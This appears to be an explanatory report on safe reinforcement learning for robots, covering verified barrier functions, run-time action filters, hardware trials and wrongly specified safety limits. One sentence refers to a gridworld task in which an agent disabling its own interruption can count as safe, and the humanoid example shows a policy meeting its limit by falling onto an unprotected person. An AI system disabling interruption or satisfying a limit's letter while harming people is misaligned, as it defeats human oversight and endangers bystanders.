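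A neural network can represent B, but its shape is too complicated to check exactly at infinitely many states. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) divides the state space into small regions (triangles, if there are two state variables) and calculates straight-line upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the system's dynamics in each one. Suppose the second condition allows B to rise at a rate of up to 0.05. If the bounds show that some action keeps B's rate of change below −0.1 throughout a region, the region passes. If they show that every action makes B rise faster than 0.05 at some state in the region, that state is a counterexample and B is invalid. If the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the region along its longest edge and tries again.

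This method certified all six networks in the experiments. On a network with two layers of 64 units, it took 1.7 seconds, while dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas over the real numbers, took 635 seconds. On a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, it took 145 seconds, and dReal ran out of time. The slowest proof took 36 minutes and required checking about three million regions, although its network had only two layers of 64 units, so the difficulty depends on more than the size of the network. Halving the width of every region in every direction multiplies the number of regions by 4 in a system with two state variables, and by 64 in a quadrotor with six.

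The verifier also needs a mathematical description of the dynamics. According to *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026), most methods for verifying neural barrier functions assume full knowledge of the system, and many rely on solvers whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. A proof for a car with good brakes does not apply to the same car with worn brakes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a proof in continuous time does not automatically apply to a controller that acts only at intervals.

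A feasibility function F for a particular policy allows a similar check. If every state with F(x) ≤ 0 satisfies the limit, and the policy always moves from such a state to a state with F(x′) ≤ 0, then the policy is safe for ever from all of them. The values of F don't have to be accurate, as long as their signs pass this test. The check would catch the earlier mistake in the discounted reachability function for the late-braking car. That function is −0.76 at (8, 3), which wrongly suggests that the state is feasible, but it is 0.05 at the next state, (5, 3).

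*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, 2024), by FPI's first author, addresses this gap. It trains reachability functions and searches for counterexamples to them, with one added training technique that enlarges the feasible region and another that makes the network faster to verify. The method produced verified functions on all nine benchmark tasks. Verification is much stronger evidence than a grid test that finds no violations, but it applies to those functions and not to the networks that FPI-SAC learned.

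Verifying a barrier function also does not verify the trained policy. The second condition requires only that a suitable action exists, and the policy may output a different one.

### Filtering actions at run time

A run-time filter checks each action that the policy proposes and replaces any unsafe action, usually with the closest safe one. For example, when the late-braking car is at (4, 3), the policy proposes to hold its speed, which would lead to (1, 3), where a collision is unavoidable. A filter that uses the maximum feasible region brakes instead, which leads to (2, 2), and the car then stops in time. With an exact filter, the car is safe from every feasible state, although the policy alone would always crash at speed 3.

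Filters differ in how they decide whether an action is safe. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) uses barrier functions and a model of the robot. At each control step, its filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the motor torques closest to the policy's that satisfy every barrier inequality. The policy needs no retraining, but the constraints hold only while the problem has a solution.

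A filter can also simulate the proposed action followed by a fallback policy for a fixed number of steps, as one of the two filters in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) does. For the car at (5, 3), holding speed for one step and then braking fully would leave gaps of 2, 0 and −1, so the filter should reject holding speed. A filter that simulated only two steps would miss the collision on the third. The simulation must therefore be long enough to reach a state that is safe for ever, such as the car being parked.

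A single fallback policy can be too restrictive. For example, full braking may be the wrong response if a car can steer round an obstacle. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) simulates several fallback policies in parallel, finds those that stay safe, and uses one of them to set the constraint on the next action. In simulated tests, the calculation took a few milliseconds on average. The safety proof assumes that the designer has already certified the fallback policies.

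Learned filters do not need a model. The method in *FAITH* trains a safety critic Q_h(x, u), which estimates the lowest achievable value of the worst future h after action u. A second network then learns to correct the policy's action u_π by minimising

‖u − u_π‖² + w max(0, Q_h(x, u) + m),

where m is a safety margin and w is a large weight. If u_π is already safe, the best correction is zero. If no action is safe, the second term is positive everywhere, so a large w favours the action with the least predicted harm. An exact minimum of this expression has a predicted harm within D²/w of the lowest possible, where D is the greatest distance between two actions. With D = 2 and w = 100, that is 0.04.

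The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) takes a fixed number of gradient steps in search of an action that its critic accepts. If it finds none, it hands control to a learned fallback policy, although a safe action may still exist.

| Method | What it checks | Model needed | If no safe action exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified barrier function | some action keeps the system in the region, from every state in it | yes | the proof fails, and the designer must change the region |
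| Barrier filter | the action satisfies the barrier inequality now | usually | the optimisation has no solution, so the robot needs a fallback |
| Simulated fallback | the action and the fallback stay safe for a fixed time | yes | the fallback can only do its best |
| Learned critic | the predicted worst future h is zero or less | no | least predicted harm, or a learned fallback |

*FAITH* tested a learned filter at the largest scale so far, on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. Without the filter, the robot stayed out of these areas in 80.37% of 4,096 runs. The filter raised this to 99.95% and kept 97% of the unfiltered return. A simpler barrier filter reached the same safety rate but kept 86% to 90% of the return.

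A rate of 99.95% means two failures. Both were avoidable, because the robot always started at rest outside the protected areas and could have stayed safe by standing still. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.15% at 95% confidence. *FAITH* accordingly describes the critic's output as an estimate and claims no formal guarantee.

A second test began each run with a push. The learned filter kept the robot out of the protected areas in 85.45% of runs, and the best barrier filter did so in 84.52%. With 4,096 runs each, chance alone could produce a difference that small. The learned filter also had a lower return, 80.0 compared with 115.5, because the robot gave up its balance to avoid the protected areas.

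Adding a filter to a finished policy can reduce its return, because the policy was trained with its actions carried out unchanged. In a Safety Gym task with the Car robot, a policy trained without the filter's corrections had a return of 8.96 when they were added afterwards, compared with 19.20 for a policy trained with them. *FAITH* proves that, from every feasible state, the best return achievable by training with a perfect filter equals that of the best safe policy. A perfect filter must keep the system in the maximum feasible region and change an action only when that action would take the system out of it.

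Filters also depend on the same sensors as the policy. If the car's true state is (5, 3) but its sensor reads (6, 3), an exact filter would let the car hold its speed, and it would crash. *Physical AI* therefore lists up-to-date state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a filter, along with feasible corrections and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

### Trials on real machines

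Tan and colleagues flew their quadrotor without a run-time filter, so their trial shows what a policy trained with a multiplier can do on its own. The drone flew a 12-leg circuit past four virtual cylinders, which were represented by physical objects. The narrowest gap was 1.01 metres. The drone reached all 12 goals but went 8 cm into a cylinder on one leg. It had no intrusions in a separate set of about ten flights, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

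The conditions were favourable because motion-capture cameras tracked the drone's position and the policy received the exact position and size of every obstacle. The simulated tests measured collisions from the drone's centre of mass, so its rotors could hit an obstacle without a collision being recorded, unless the obstacle sizes already allow for the drone's width.

The training constraint helps explain why the drone flew so close. It limits a smooth approximation to the highest cost in a flight to 0.35, which corresponds to a clearance of about 26 cm at the closest moment. In the 10,240 simulated flights, this measure averaged 0.571, over the limit, and 0.44% of flights ended in a collision. The constraint combines 256 flights into one number, so at the published settings one flight could collide and the batch would still meet the limit if the others stayed well clear. The convergence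 theorem guarantees only that training will keep returning to policies that nearly meet this combined limit.

The trials with filters are harder to assess. *FAITH* ran its controller on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid, with boxes in place of a person. After a light push the robot regained its balance, and after a strong one it fell away from the boxes. These were demonstrations, and the paper gives no failure rates. The controller acted 50 times a second but received new distance readings only 10 times a second, so a person walking at 1 m/s could move 10 cm between readings.

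*Policy Library CBF* reports trials of its filter on a wheeled rover among pedestrians and on a quadrotor among virtual moving obstacles. The trials show that the filter can run on real hardware, but not how often it fails.

### When the limit itself is wrong

Verification and filtering can enforce only the limit the designer wrote down. In the humanoid experiments, h measures how far the robot's body enters a protected area, and falling over does not count as unsafe. The robot therefore stays within the limit by falling away from the person in front of it. If someone else is standing behind it, outside any protected area, the robot can fall on them without breaking the limit. *FAITH* acknowledges that its evaluation leaves out the severity of impacts and injuries to people.

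A limit can also forbid too much. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) studies a robot that handles used batteries, where a metal object causes a short circuit if it touches both terminals at once. Touching one terminal is harmless. If d₁ and d₂ are the distances from the object to the two terminals and m is a margin, a suitable limit is

h(x) = m − max(d₁, d₂) ≤ 0,

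which requires the object to stay away from at least one terminal. Replacing the maximum with a minimum would keep it away from both and could prevent the robot from doing its job. The paper examines how this choice, the size of the margin and the fallback action affect both safety and usefulness. In the gridworld interruption task, a similar choice about the constraint determined whether disabling an interruption counted as safe.

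Some limits are difficult to write down at all, such as how closely a car may pass a cyclist without frightening him. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn the cost function from people's judgements instead. An annotator compares two recorded runs, says which is safer, and labels each as safe or unsafe. The usual Bradley-Terry model assigns each run a learned cost C and assumes that the annotator prefers run 1 with probability

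1/(1 + exp(C₁ − C₂)).

Training adjusts the costs to match the annotator's choices, giving safe runs costs below zero and unsafe runs costs above it. The policy must then keep the average learned cost at or below zero.

This model can predict every comparison and label correctly and still underestimate the risk. Suppose the true budget is 5 per run, nine runs in ten cost 2, and the tenth costs 50. The average is 6.8, so the policy is over budget. If the model assigns a cost of −1 to each safe run and 1 to the unsafe run, the learned average is −0.8 and the policy appears to be within budget. Li and colleagues argue that real costs are often skewed this way, because one collision tends to lead to others.

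They address the problem by training the model to give unsafe runs a cost above some positive number δ. In the example, a cost of 10 for the unsafe run would raise the average to 0.1 and reveal the violation. But somebody must also choose δ. During policy training, their algorithm adjusts it until the predicted share of unsafe runs matches the share that annotators report. This adjustment would not help in the example, because the model already predicts the correct share, 10%.

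The method nevertheless worked well in their tests. The table gives the true average cost on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with the return in brackets. All three algorithms use a Lagrange multiplier, but only the first has access to the true cost.

| Task and budget | True cost | Bradley-Terry | With δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 27.0 (24.3) | 18.5 (23.4) |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 41.9 (4.1) | 34.9 (3.2) |
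| Button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 50.8 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) |

The standard model exceeded the budget by 20% to 35% on these tasks, while the corrected one stayed within it. Of the values of δ tested, 1 gave the best results and 2 made the policy too cautious. The researchers could compare these values against the true cost, which a designer who needs to learn the constraint does not have.

Li and colleagues also assume that annotators never make mistakes or contradict themselves. Because the learned constraint limits an average, a policy that satisfies it may still have unsafe runs. Errors would matter more in a hard state constraint learned from data. If the learned position of the wall is one unit too far away, the small car's best policy drives into the real wall, and a verifier using the same learned limit would certify that policy as safe.
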